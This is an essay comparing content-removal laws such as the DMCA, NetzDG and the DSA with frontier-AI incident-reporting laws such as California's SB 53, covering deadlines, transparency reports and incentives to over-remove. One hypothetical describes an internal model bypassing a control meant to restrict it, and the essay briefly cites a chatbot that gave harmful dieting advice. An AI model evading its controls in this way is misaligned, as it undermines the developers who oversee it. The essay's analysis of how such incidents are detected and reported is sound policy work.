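# What Content-Removal Laws Teach About Incident Reporting for Frontier AI

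## What content-removal laws and AI incident laws ask of companies

A notice-and-action law requires an online platform to handle reports that it hosts unlawful content, or rewards it for doing so. The oldest major one, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, shields platforms from copyright claims over what their users upload if they take material down when a rightsholder complains. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the US TAKE IT DOWN Act and the online safety laws of Australia and the United Kingdom extended the idea to other content, such as hate speech and intimate images. A platform that carries millions of posts can examine the ones people report, even though it cannot examine every post before it appears.

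AI incident laws are much newer than content-removal laws. California adopted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's AI Act contains a comparable duty. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes an AI incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system's behaviour directly harms someone. The state laws cover only frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and only grave events, which they call "critical safety incidents". The EU law uses the term "serious incident" and defines it mainly by harm that has already occurred. Under all of these laws, the company must report the incident to a public authority.

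Under both kinds of law, a private company with a financial stake in the outcome makes the first judgement about a harmful event. There are more than 25 years of evidence about how companies behave in this position under content laws, but very little so far under the AI laws.

### One notice, from complaint to appeal

Suppose a diner writes on a review site that a restaurant served spoiled fish. The owner says this is false and reports the review as defamatory. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) describes the next steps under the DSA. The owner's notice should give the exact location of the review (normally its web address), an explanation of why it is unlawful, the owner's name and contact details, and a statement of good faith. The site confirms receipt, has staff or software assess the claim, and tells the owner the outcome and how to contest it. If the site removes the review or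 makes it less visible, it must give the diner a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The diner can appeal to the site itself and then to an outside dispute body.

The DSA does not oblige the site to remove anything. Husovec reports that negotiators discussed such a duty and decided against it because they feared that platforms would delete lawful content whenever they were in doubt. Instead, a host that knows an item is unlawful and fails to act quickly loses its protection from liability for that item. A court can then decide under ordinary national or EU law whether the host owes damages. A host counts as knowing if a notice would let a diligent host recognise, without a detailed legal examination, that the item is unlawful. A notice about the spoiled fish would probably not meet that standard, since the site cannot know who is telling the truth.

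A site can therefore comply with the DSA's procedural rules and still face a claim over its review if it reaches the wrong answer. It can also breach those rules despite reaching the right answer, for instance by never confirming receipt.

### One AI incident, from detection to containment

An AI incident may come to light when an engineer at a frontier developer reads activity logs and finds that a model used inside the company has bypassed a control meant to restrict it. Unlike a content-removal request, this discovery comes with no complainant or web address. The engineer tells a superior, and a team tries to work out what the model did, which version did it, who else is running that version and whether anyone has been harmed. An investigation can also start when a customer notices strange behaviour or a security researcher writes to the company. According to the California Legislature's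 *SB 53* digest, both developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The team must then decide whether the event meets the legal definition, and many worrying events will not. If this one does, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model, according to the statutory text reproduced by CounselStack. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

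The company contains the incident while it prepares the report. It might revoke the model's access to certain systems, switch off a feature, or withdraw the model. California's 15-day deadline applies only to the report, whereas a content law with a removal deadline limits how long a company can take to remove the content.

### Five features for comparing the laws

The laws differ in many details, so this section compares them on the same five features: what triggers a company's duty, the deadline, published reporting, correction of errors and enforcement.

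The trigger is the event that starts the clock. In the restaurant case it is the arrival of the notice, and in the engineer's case it is discovery. When SB 53 was still a bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a report due within 15 days of the incident, but the statute counts from discovery. If a model did something dangerous in January and nobody noticed until March, a report filed promptly after discovery would be weeks late under the committee's wording but on time under the statute.

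A separate EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist material, while the DSA requires a "timely" decision, for which lawmakers deliberately set no fixed deadline. France tried a 24-hour rule for manifestly illegal content, but its Constitutional Council struck the law down in 2020 for interfering with freedom of expression. There is still a case for speed. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) used measured removal times to simulate how posts spread. Prompt removal cut the spread markedly, but removal after more than a couple of weeks made almost no difference. Delays of about that length were typical on most platforms.

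Many content-removal laws require platforms to publish transparency reports, in which they count the notices they received and say what they did with them. Under California's AI incident law, the state's Office of Emergency Services, rather than the companies, will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027 (McGuireWoods, 2025). The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

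For content removal, correcting errors means giving users a way to get their posts restored. Under the DMCA, a user can file a counter-notice, which is a formal objection to the removal. AI incident reporting involves no removed post to restore. The errors to correct are initial accounts that turn out to be wrong and incidents that a company should have reported but did not.

Enforcement takes two basic forms. Goldman and Schwemer's Verfassungsblog article *How the DMCA Anticipated the DSA's Due Process Obligations* (2024) contrasts the American safe harbour, which a platform can choose whether to qualify for, with Europe's direct obligations. A platform that ignores a DMCA notice loses a defence but does not breach a duty to remove the content. The AI incident laws impose direct obligations. California's civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California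 Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. NetzDG allowed fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures, but not for a single wrong decision.

### Why platforms remove too much

Over-removal is the taking down of lawful content to avoid legal risk, and a few lines of arithmetic show why a sensible company might do it. Let p be the chance that a reported item is unlawful. Let L be what the platform loses if it keeps an item that proves unlawful, and B what it loses if it removes an item that was lawful. Keeping the item has an expected cost of pL, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. The platform does better by removing whenever

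pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + L).

Suppose L is 100 and B is 1. The threshold is then 1/101, or just under 1%. If a hundred reported posts each have a 1% chance of being unlawful, the platform saves money by deleting them all, even though about 99 are lawful. If a wrongful removal cost the platform 25 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 20%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the platform would remove only posts that were more likely than not to be unlawful.

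The platform could investigate before deciding, but that also costs money. If an investigation costs c and settles whether the complaint is valid, it is better than outright removal only when c is less than (1 − p)B. With B at 1, an investigation that costs more than 1 is never worth paying for, however doubtful the complaint.

*An Economic Model of Online Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a slightly different model. The platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful, and it hosts content up to the point where its revenue from an item equals the damages it expects to pay. With revenue of 1 and damages of 100, the cut-off is again a 1% probability of harm. The best cut-off for society is higher, because a post also has value to its author and readers. If the post were worth 20 in total and the possible harm were 100, that cut-off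 would be 20%, and removing posts between 1% and 20% would be over-removal. This result depends on both imperfect information and benefits that the platform does not collect. If either were absent, full liability would work well.

Notices should help with the first condition, since the complainant often knows more than the platform, but only if the complainant has checked the claim. If sending notices is free and carries no risk, a complainant may as well send them about everything, and the platform then bears the liability without having learned anything.

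Legal scholars have long discussed why B is low. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) argued that full liability would make internet providers censor too much because their incentives differ from those of their users. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) focuses on the comparison with the original speaker. Liability makes everyone more cautious, but a person exposing fraud at a company has reasons to take the risk, while the message board that carries the accusation has hardly any.

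*Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022) supports this with an experiment in which 148 students played a game that had these incentives but didn't mention platforms. A player in the platform's role had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, where "yes" stood for a takedown. Each item wrongly kept added ten percentage points to the risk of losing all earnings from a set of five rounds. A wrongful takedown cost nothing unless the other player paid to punish it. In the last 15 rounds, 42% of initial decisions were wrong, and 72% of those errors were wrongful takedowns. That share was larger than at the start, so players had learned to err in that direction. When a second group could appeal to an outside body at the platform's expense, which raised B in the terms used above, the two kinds of error became almost equally common.

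The maze experiment with students is evidence about the incentive, but much weaker evidence about companies. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2015, later expanded) collects field studies. In a 2004 study, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then sent them bogus infringement notices, and seven took the essay down. The list includes the fair caveat that most of these studies concern copyright and that many of the researchers had a particular interest in free expression. B is also not always small. Google contests many requests to delist search results under Europe's "right to be forgotten", and Fiala and Husovec suggest that it does so because complete results are its product.

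### Three differences that any transfer must survive

Content-removal laws can rely on complaints because people outside the platform can see the content. The person defamed or the copyright owner often finds it before the platform's staff do. With AI incidents, often only the developer knows, since a model may misbehave in a research environment that customers can't access. SB 53 addresses part of this problem. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation (TFAIA, SB 53)* (2025). Public reporting can't cover incidents that only the developer sees. Dixon and Frase found only two databases that tried to collect all publicly known AI incidents, and both depended on people sending in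 media reports. Some incidents do happen in public. In 2023, a US eating-disorder charity took down a chatbot that had reportedly given harmful dieting advice to the people it was meant to help. For hidden incidents, no outsider can send the notice that would start a reporting deadline, so the deadline has to run from the developer's own discovery, which depends on how hard the developer chooses to look.

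Removal also usually deals with a single item. A DSA notice must point to specific content, and it gives the platform knowledge of that content only. Deleting the restaurant review leaves every other review in place. A fault in an AI model may be present wherever the model runs, so an incident in one customer's account is a warning about all the others, and the only certain way to contain it may be to withdraw a service that many people rely on. Content law faces a similar problem with web-hosting companies, which may be unable to take down one page without taking down the whole site. Husovec explains that the DSA does not expect a host in that position to act. AI developers will sometimes be in the same position, but excusing them from acting would leave the danger in place wherever the model runs.

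Excessive caution also affects different people under the two kinds of law. Removing too much content harms speakers who did nothing wrong and the people who would have read their posts. Reporting a trivial event mainly burdens the authority, whose staff must read the report and may overlook an important one if too many arrive. An incident law can therefore allow many more false alarms than a content law should, as long as the authority can still sort through the reports.

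## The Digital Millennium Copyright Act: removal in exchange for immunity

In the late 1990s, copyright owners wanted online companies to be liable for whatever their users posted, as a publisher is for what it prints. The companies replied that no staff could review millions of posts the way newspaper editors review a page. Congress settled the dispute in 1998 with section 512 of the copyright statute, the part of the DMCA that shields companies from damages if they remove material on complaint. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) notes that other countries have adopted the procedure and that companies use it as a template for handling complaints about trademarks and abusive posts.

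### From notice to restoration

Section 512, as published on the US government's govinfo site, contains four safe harbours. They cover connecting people to the internet, making temporary copies to speed up access, hosting users' material, and linking to material elsewhere, as search engines do. The rules for hosts are the most detailed.

Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a stranger's blog. She writes to the agent that the company hosting the blog must have registered with the US Copyright Office to receive complaints. Her notice needs a signature, the name of the work, the location of the copy, her contact details and a statement that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She must also state that her information is accurate and that she is entitled to act for the copyright owner. Only the last statement is under penalty of perjury. If the notice lacks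 one of these elements, it generally does not count as giving the host knowledge of the infringement. But if it identifies the work, the copy and the sender, the host must take reasonable steps to get the rest.

The host then has to remove the picture "expeditiously", but the statute doesn't define that word or set a deadline. A host has no duty to look for infringements, but even without a notice, it loses its protection if it knows of one, or of facts that make one obvious, and fails to act.

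To be protected from a claim by the blogger, the host must promptly tell him that it has taken the picture down. He can reply with a counter-notice in which he states, under penalty of perjury, his good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, gives his name, address and telephone number, and agrees that a federal court may hear a case against him. The host forwards this to the photographer and must restore the picture between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless she reports that she has gone to court to stop him. A host that follows the procedure will therefore keep even an obviously lawful picture offline for at least two working weeks, although the statute sets no maximum time for taking it down in the first place.

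Under section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing, or that its removal was a mistake, must pay the damages and legal costs of those injured. Section 512(i) requires companies in all four categories to adopt and reasonably implement a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute does not specify how many infringements make a repeat infringer, or whether an unproven accusation counts. Most of the companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed treat each notice as a strike and close the account after a certain number. One suspends a user's posting rights at the second notice because it decided that this was the only safe reading of "repeat".

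### What the requests contained

In the most thorough study of these notices, Urban and colleagues randomly sampled 1,826 of 108,331,663 requests sent between May and October 2013. Law students compared each sampled request with the material it targeted. Nearly all of the requests asked Google to remove links from its web search results. Agents hired by copyright owners sent most of them, and every request in the sample appeared to come from an automated system.

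In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material was plainly not the work named in the complaint. Scaled up to the full set, that is about 4.5 million requests, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and another, for the television series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*.

A larger share, 28.4%, raised some clear question about validity. About 15% of all requests did not meet the statute's requirements, for example because they did not properly identify the work or the copy. Some pointed to a whole page of search results, in one case the 397th page. Another 7.3% targeted material that might be protected by fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and parody.

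The researchers say the "questionable" requests needed human review, but they don't claim that the requests were invalid or that Google should have refused them. More than two-thirds of the sample targeted file-sharing sites or search engines for shared files, so some of the misdirected requests may have removed pirated copies of someone else's work. But the reviewers gave senders the benefit of the doubt whenever a link no longer worked, and Google had withheld duplicates and some of the requests it rejected, both of which would make the error rate look lower than it was. Google helped pay for the research, though the researchers say it had no influence on the methods or results.

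Automation was not the only source of error. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses were the usual senders, 70% raised serious questions. One person sent more than half of them, and all of hers were probably invalid. Companies told the researchers that first-time and occasional senders were the most likely to misunderstand the law or abuse it. Some large agents made a different error and kept asking Google to remove links to four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. MarkMonitor/DtecNet sent the most of these requests, more than 57,000.

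### What a voluntary record can show

This research was possible only because Google chose to share the notices, which Section 512 does not require anyone to publish. They came from Lumen, a public archive founded as Chilling Effects, to which companies may send copies of the complaints they receive. Google began doing so in 2002, after a controversy over the Church of Scientology's demands to remove links to a website critical of it. Twitter joined in 2012. When Urban and colleagues wrote, these were still the only two major contributors, and Google's contributions left out YouTube. With archived notices, outsiders can check a complaint against the material it targets, which they cannot do with a table of totals. But they could not learn from the archived notices how other companies behaved, and the companies themselves reported knowing little about one another's practices.

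Google also publishes statistics that it says cover more than 95% of the copyright requests for its search engine since July 2011. These show an enormous rise in volume. Google Search processed over five billion removal requests in 2025, or around 10,000 a minute, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Link-Busters, an agent working mainly for book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of them.

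| Outcome at Google Search, 2025 | Approximate share of requests |
|---|---|
| Google removed the link | 54% |
| The link was not yet in Google's index, so Google blocked it in advance | 35% |
| Someone had already reported the link | 8% |
| Google found a problem and took no action | 3% |

The 3% includes only the mistakes that Google noticed, so it is not an error rate. Senders in 2025 targeted Wikipedia entries, *New York Times* articles, dictionaries and government websites. TorrentFreak reports that Google usually catches such errors when the site is well known, but what happens to small sites is unclear. TorrentFreak also credits Link-Busters with a good record, since the company concentrates on a limited group of pirate libraries. If that is right, the error rate among all requests may have fallen since 2013 while the number of mistaken requests rose. Nobody appears to have repeated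 the 2013 comparison on the newer requests, so the present rate is unknown.

Microsoft's figures for its Bing search engine have a similar gap. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* lists 254,670,551 links that copyright owners reported between January and June 2026, of which Bing accepted 99.71%. The total leaves out requests that Microsoft rejected in a preliminary review, so the true acceptance rate is lower, but outsiders can't calculate by how much. A company can also stop publishing its figures. Google's copyright report stopped updating in the summer of 2025 and added 2.1 billion links at once when it resumed in September, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Search's DMCA Transparency Report Resumes, Adds 2.1 Billion 'Pirate' URLs*.

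### What the immunity is worth

A platform removes material more readily when L, its loss from keeping an unlawful item, is large and B, its loss from removing a lawful one, is small. US copyright law makes L large. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Section 512 makes B small, because a host is not liable to anyone for removing material in good faith, as long as it offers the counter-notice procedure.

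Interviews with platforms fit this account. Four services told Urban and colleagues that they removed everything listed in the notices they received. Another, which had a careful review board, described each decision to reject a notice as "betting the company". The incentive is specific to copyright. When researchers reported AI-generated nude images to X, it removed all of those reported as copyright infringements and none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

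Not every company complies so readily. Most of the platforms in the interviews received few enough notices for people to read them, and some sites with loyal communities asked senders to withdraw weak claims. Losing their users' trust would have harmed those sites more, so B was higher. But at least one of those sites still removed the item when the sender refused to withdraw the claim.

The Supreme Court has since reduced L for some companies, in a case about Cox Communications, an internet access provider. A company like Cox has nothing to take down, because the files sit on its customers' computers, but it must still have a policy on repeat infringers to qualify for the safe harbour. According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about customers who were sharing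 music. Cox had a 13-strike policy. Over those two years it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

In an earlier case brought by the music company BMG, a federal appeals court held in 2018 that Cox had lost the safe harbour because it had not reasonably implemented its policy. Cox faced the record companies' claims without that defence, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. In 2024 the appeals court upheld one of the two grounds of liability, contributory infringement, but ordered a new trial on damages.

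The Supreme Court heard the case on 1 December 2025 and ruled 9–0 for Cox on 25 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Lower courts had long held a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The majority instead required intent, which can be proved only by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement. Continuing to serve a customer after thousands of notices does not meet either test. Sony objected that this would leave the safe harbour without a purpose, because there would be no liability for it to protect against. The majority answered that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses from liability".

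Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority's rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". She seems to be right about the incentive for access providers, even if the majority was right about the law. A provider that does not encourage piracy now has little to gain from closing a customer's account.

The position of hosts is less clear. Mass Law Blog argues that any online provider may now ignore takedown notices if it stays within the Court's two conditions. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) defends the ruling and rejects the idea that the DMCA no longer has any practical effect, but accepts that a site like YouTube could now argue that it lacked intent even after receiving a specific notice. But six days after the Supreme Court ruled, a California court let a photographer's claims against Twitter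 proceed, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. He alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures, whereas Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The court decided only that he could sue, assuming his allegations were true, and higher courts may disagree. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, the lawyer Suzanne Hengl expected no "material shift" in online enforcement.

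Search engines may have gained the most from the ruling. Cotropia and Gibson suggest that knowingly linking to infringing material may no longer create liability unless the search engine encourages the infringement. Bing nevertheless accepted removal requests for almost every link in its report for the first half of 2026. Nearly half of that period came before the ruling, so the figure is weak evidence of how Bing responded to it. Still, removal is likely to continue, for three reasons. Companies can still be liable if they profit directly from infringement they could control, the automated removal systems are already in place, and deletion can still be cheaper even when infringement is unlikely. Suppose that deleting a lawful item costs a company $100 in goodwill, and that the ruling cut its expected loss from keeping an infringing item from $10,000 to $1,000. Deletion would then be cheaper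 whenever the chance of infringement was above about 9%, compared with about 1% before the ruling.

Rightsholders and platforms had long disagreed about section 512. In Urban and colleagues' interviews, both sides called it fundamental, but rightsholders considered it inadequate against large-scale piracy, especially by foreign sites outside the reach of US courts. Smaller platforms feared that Congress or the courts would come to expect the expensive filters that the largest companies use. The Copyright Office largely sided with rightsholders in its review, *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020). It concluded that the balance Congress intended was askew and recommended adjusting the statute without replacing it.

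The ABA Journal reported that after the Cox ruling, the Recording Industry Association of America asked policymakers to "look closely" at its impact, while Cox said that internet providers "are not copyright police". *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that Congress might need to overturn the decision or make access providers block certain sites. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) disputes this and says that the existing cooperation between platforms and copyright owners survives. Another IPWatchdog article, *The Real-World Implications of the Supreme Court's Cox Decision* (2026), says that the threat of liability produced that cooperation. Both could be true for a while, since companies may keep cooperating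 after the threat has weakened. If the second article is right, though, the cooperation will be hard to restore once it lapses, because the DMCA itself never required it.

### Why few people contest a removal

A user whose lawful material is removed can send a counter-notice or sue the sender of the takedown notice under section 512(f), but hardly anyone does either. Only one of the platforms and rightsholders that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many platforms, including some that handled thousands of takedown notices, received none. The samples of Google requests also contained no counter-notices, but this is weak evidence because search engines have no duty to tell a website's owner about a removal.

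The interviews suggest several reasons. The typical user knows little about copyright and finds the notice frightening. To object, the user has to give the complainant a name and address and risk a federal lawsuit against a company with far better lawyers. One platform described men accused of abuse who filed copyright complaints against their former wives' photographs to learn where the women lived. Even a successful objection takes at least ten business days, by which time a political advertisement or a small shop's seasonal offer may be worthless. Some platforms' terms of service also free them from any duty to restore material.

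These obstacles do little to stop people who are out of reach of US courts, so they can deter an American user with a good case more than a foreign pirate. One rightsholder sent nearly 9,000 notices to Google over two years and received seven counter-notices. Two followed the rightsholder's administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew it would not sue them in those countries.

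Users do object when more is at stake. One platform that permanently closed accounts after three strikes found that users usually did not contest the first two notices but were much more willing to contest the third. A low number of objections is therefore poor evidence that removals are correct.

Lawsuits under section 512(f) have seldom helped. In an early exception in 2004, a court found that the voting-machine maker Diebold had misrepresented its copyright claims to suppress embarrassing material. In the best-known case, Stephanie Lenz sued in 2007 after Universal Music had YouTube remove her short home video of her small child dancing to a Prince song. The federal appeals court in California held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but it asked only whether the sender honestly believed the use was unauthorised, however unreasonable that belief. A careless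 sender can usually meet that test, and when software sends the notice automatically, there is no belief for a court to examine.

The potential damages also discourage victims of false notices from suing. A platform that keeps infringing material risks up to $150,000 per work even if the owner proves no loss, while the sender of a false notice pays only for the harm the victim can prove. Several platforms told the researchers that lawsuits over false notices were too slow, costly and uncertain to be worth bringing. Senders therefore have little reason to pay for better checks.

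Urban and colleagues proposed moving some of this risk to the sender. Under their plan, senders would swear to the accuracy of the infringement claim itself, the ten-day wait would end, and victims of false notices could recover larger damages more easily. Users would still have to learn of the removal, work out that it was wrong and object. EU law also leaves this to users, but they can appeal to the platform without consenting to a lawsuit.

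## Germany's NetzDG: 24 hours, seven days and large fines

The DMCA rewards removal with immunity, whereas Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) made handling complaints a legal duty and threatened fines of up to €50 million. The German law took full effect on 1 January 2018. According to *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019), the justice ministry drafted it after online agitation against refugees peaked in 2015 and 2016 and attempts at self-regulation failed. Critics warned that platforms would delete lawful speech in bulk. The evidence on whether they did is weaker than either side tended to admit, largely because of how the platforms counted complaints.

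### What the Act required

The Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) lists sections of the existing Criminal Code, including those on incitement to hatred, threats, insult, defamation and the symbols of banned organisations. It created no new offences. The main duties applied to profit-making social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. Journalistic sites and services for individual communication were exempt.

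Suppose a user complains to a social network about two comments under a news story. One flatly denies the Holocaust, which is a crime in Germany. Because that comment is "manifestly unlawful", the network has 24 hours from the complaint to delete it or block access to it from Germany. The other comment accuses a named councillor of taking bribes, which may be true. If content is unlawful but not manifestly so, the network must act immediately, and as a rule within seven days. It can take longer if the decision depends on a disputed fact, in which case it may ask the author to comment. It can also take longer if it refers the decision to an officially recognised self-regulation body. The network must tell both the complainant and the author what it decided and why, and keep anything it removes for ten weeks as evidence.

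A network that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. The report had to give the number of complaints, the reasons for them, how many led to removal, and how quickly. It also had to describe the training and language skills of the staff who handled them.

The Federal Office of Justice, an agency under the justice ministry, enforced the Act. The maximum fine for most breaches was €5 million, which a general rule on fines against companies raised to €50 million. The Office could fine a network for a defective complaints procedure or an incomplete report, but generally not for a single wrong decision. *Evaluation des NetzDG* (Eifert 2020), which the ministry commissioned, reports that the ministry's guidelines excused mistakes in difficult cases, such as satire on the edge of criminality, if the network had made reasonable efforts. If a fine depended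 on content being unlawful, the Office was supposed to ask a court to confirm that first.

Fining platforms for systemic failure rather than individual mistakes weakens their incentive to remove too much. With the earlier removal threshold, B/(B + L), suppose B, the loss from removing a lawful post, is €1. If each unlawful post left online raises the chance of a €50 million fine by one in ten million, L is €5, and the platform removes posts that are more than about 17% likely to be unlawful. If every unlawful post left online led to the full fine, the platform would remove almost any reported post.

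### Manifest and other cases

The government's explanatory memorandum defined content as manifestly unlawful if establishing that it broke the law required no in-depth examination. Heldt objects that this leaves open where an in-depth examination begins. Eifert proposed judging this from the position of a reviewer with average training. By that standard, a post in a language that nobody on the review team understands would not be manifestly unlawful, even if the same post in German would be.

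All the networks Eifert surveyed found the distinction difficult, while most of the lawyers and associations considered it workable. One network put the share of manifestly unlawful content at 95%, another at 8.69%. Part of the gap may come from the content each network hosts, since one of them said that pornography cases were often clear and violations of personal rights rarely were. But an elevenfold difference suggests that the networks also applied different tests.

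The distinction seems to have had little effect on speed. In the first half of 2018, YouTube made 93% of its removals within 24 hours and Twitter made 98%, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. Eifert could not tell whether the networks thought all of this content was manifestly unlawful or dealt with every complaint within a day regardless. The Act required networks to publish times only for removals, so the reports do not show whether the networks spent longer on complaints they rejected.

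Networks rarely used the extra time to establish facts. In the first half of 2019, Twitter received almost half a million complaints and asked the users who had posted the content for comment 17 times. YouTube never asked. The seven-day limit also caused few problems. In that half-year, YouTube exceeded it in 1.7% of removals, and Instagram in about six of the 38 complaints that led to a removal (16%).

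Most of the lawyers in the survey thought 24 hours was long enough, and one campaign group thought it was too long for images of child abuse. The networks raised practical problems with long podcasts, rare languages and getting a second opinion at a weekend. One network suggested replacing the fixed deadlines with a duty to act without undue delay. Eifert fairly objected that this would make enforcement considerably more work for the Office. An official can check a timestamp against a 24-hour limit, but would have to argue about what counted as undue delay in each case.

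### Why nobody could compare the reports

The first reports, for January to June 2018, gave wildly different numbers.

| Network | Reported | Removed or blocked | How users made a complaint under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 886 complaints about 1,704 items | 362 items (21% of items) | Separate form in the help centre |
| YouTube | 214,827 items | 58,297 items (27%) | Option in the ordinary reporting tool |
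| Twitter | 264,818 complaints | 28,645 removals (11% of complaints) | Option in the ordinary reporting tool |

Facebook was the largest of the three, so its users are very unlikely to have seen so much less unlawful content. Heldt attributes the gap mainly to where Facebook put the form. A Facebook user who clicked the feedback button beside a post saw only categories from the company's own rules, such as nudity or harassment. The form for complaints under the Act was behind a link next to the company's legal information, where few people would look.

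Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) lists what the company required from users who found the form, including full contact details, the section of the Criminal Code that the content allegedly violated, an explanation of why it was unlawful and an electronic signature. According to Heldt, the form also carried a warning that false statements could be punishable, although the relevant rule did not cover statements to private companies. The justice ministry also blamed the complicated form for the low count, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*.

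If a Facebook user reported a swastika with the ordinary button, Facebook could remove it promptly and still leave the complaint out of its NetzDG report. The Act did not require networks to combine ordinary reporting with the NetzDG complaints procedure. It required only that the procedure be easy to recognise, directly accessible and permanently available, and left the design to the companies.

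The networks also counted different things. Twitter gave only the number of complaints, YouTube gave the number of items, and Facebook gave both. Even one network's figures are hard to compare over time. TikTok counted 1,050 complaints in the second half of 2019 and 141,830 in the next six months, according to *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), the federal government's reply to questions from opposition members of parliament. Unlawful content on TikTok is unlikely to have grown 135-fold in half a year. Across the main networks, complaints rose from about 485,000 in the first half of 2018 to about 806,000 a year later. Eifert notes that the rise could mean networks had made their forms easier to find or more people had heard of the Act.

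### Removal under house rules

Most networks first checked a complaint against their own community standards or guidelines, and considered German criminal law only if the content passed that check. They usually deleted content worldwide if it broke their own rules, but blocked it in Germany if it broke only German law. Heldt suggests that this order suited global companies because one deletion could remove content that was illegal in several countries. Applying the company's own rules is also cheaper than applying each country's criminal law.

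YouTube separated the two grounds in its reports from the start. In the first half of 2018, German law was the basis for 27.7% of the removals it made after complaints under the Act. By the second half of 2020, this had fallen to 2.5%, or 1,865 of 73,477 removals. The share of reported items that YouTube removed stayed between 22% and 27% throughout. Facebook first published the split for the second half of 2020, when German law accounted for 154 of 1,276 removals, or about 12%.

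These percentages do not measure the Act's effect. A post that incites hatred may break both the house rules and the Criminal Code, but a network that checks the house rules first will record only a breach of those rules. The complaint about the post may still have come through a form that exists only because of the Act. The German government similarly noted that the Act's deadlines and other duties applied to such complaints whichever rule the network used to remove the content.

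The Act may also have changed the networks' house rules. Eifert thought it plausible that the threat of fines led networks to make their rules more specific and enforce them more strictly, partly because some networks believed that removals under house rules fell outside the Act. If so, the Act could have caused some of the removals that networks recorded as breaches of their own rules. But networks were also under pressure from advertisers, journalists and other governments, and would have changed their rules to some extent anyway. Their software also removed some content before anyone could complain about it, and those removals do not appear in the reports.

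### Evidence of over-removal

The networks rejected most complaints, and the German government inferred that they were not accepting complaints automatically. This is evidence against the worst predictions of over-removal. But a network can reject most complaints and still remove many lawful posts. If only ten of 100 complaints are justified and the network removes 25 posts, it has rejected three-quarters of the complaints but removed at least 15 lawful posts.

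Measuring over-removal requires reading the removed posts and deciding which were lawful. Eifert could not do this because he had no decisions to review. He concluded that the claim of systematic over-removal was "mere speculation" and implausible, since neither the networks nor campaign groups nor the media had reported it. The lack of reports is some evidence against over-removal, because many people were looking for examples, but most people whose comments disappear do not contact a journalist. The government later said that the evaluation had found no signs of over-removal, without mentioning that Eifert had been unable to check any decisions.

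Eifert also argued that networks already had a slight reason to delete, because critics can find a hateful post that stays online, while a wrongful removal becomes known only if the author complains publicly. He thought the Act did not add to this incentive, because the Office could also fine a network that systematically removed too much for failing to run a proper complaints procedure. But the ministry's guidelines on fines discussed only unlawful content that networks had left online, so a company lawyer reading them would probably have worried much more about leaving content up than about taking it down.

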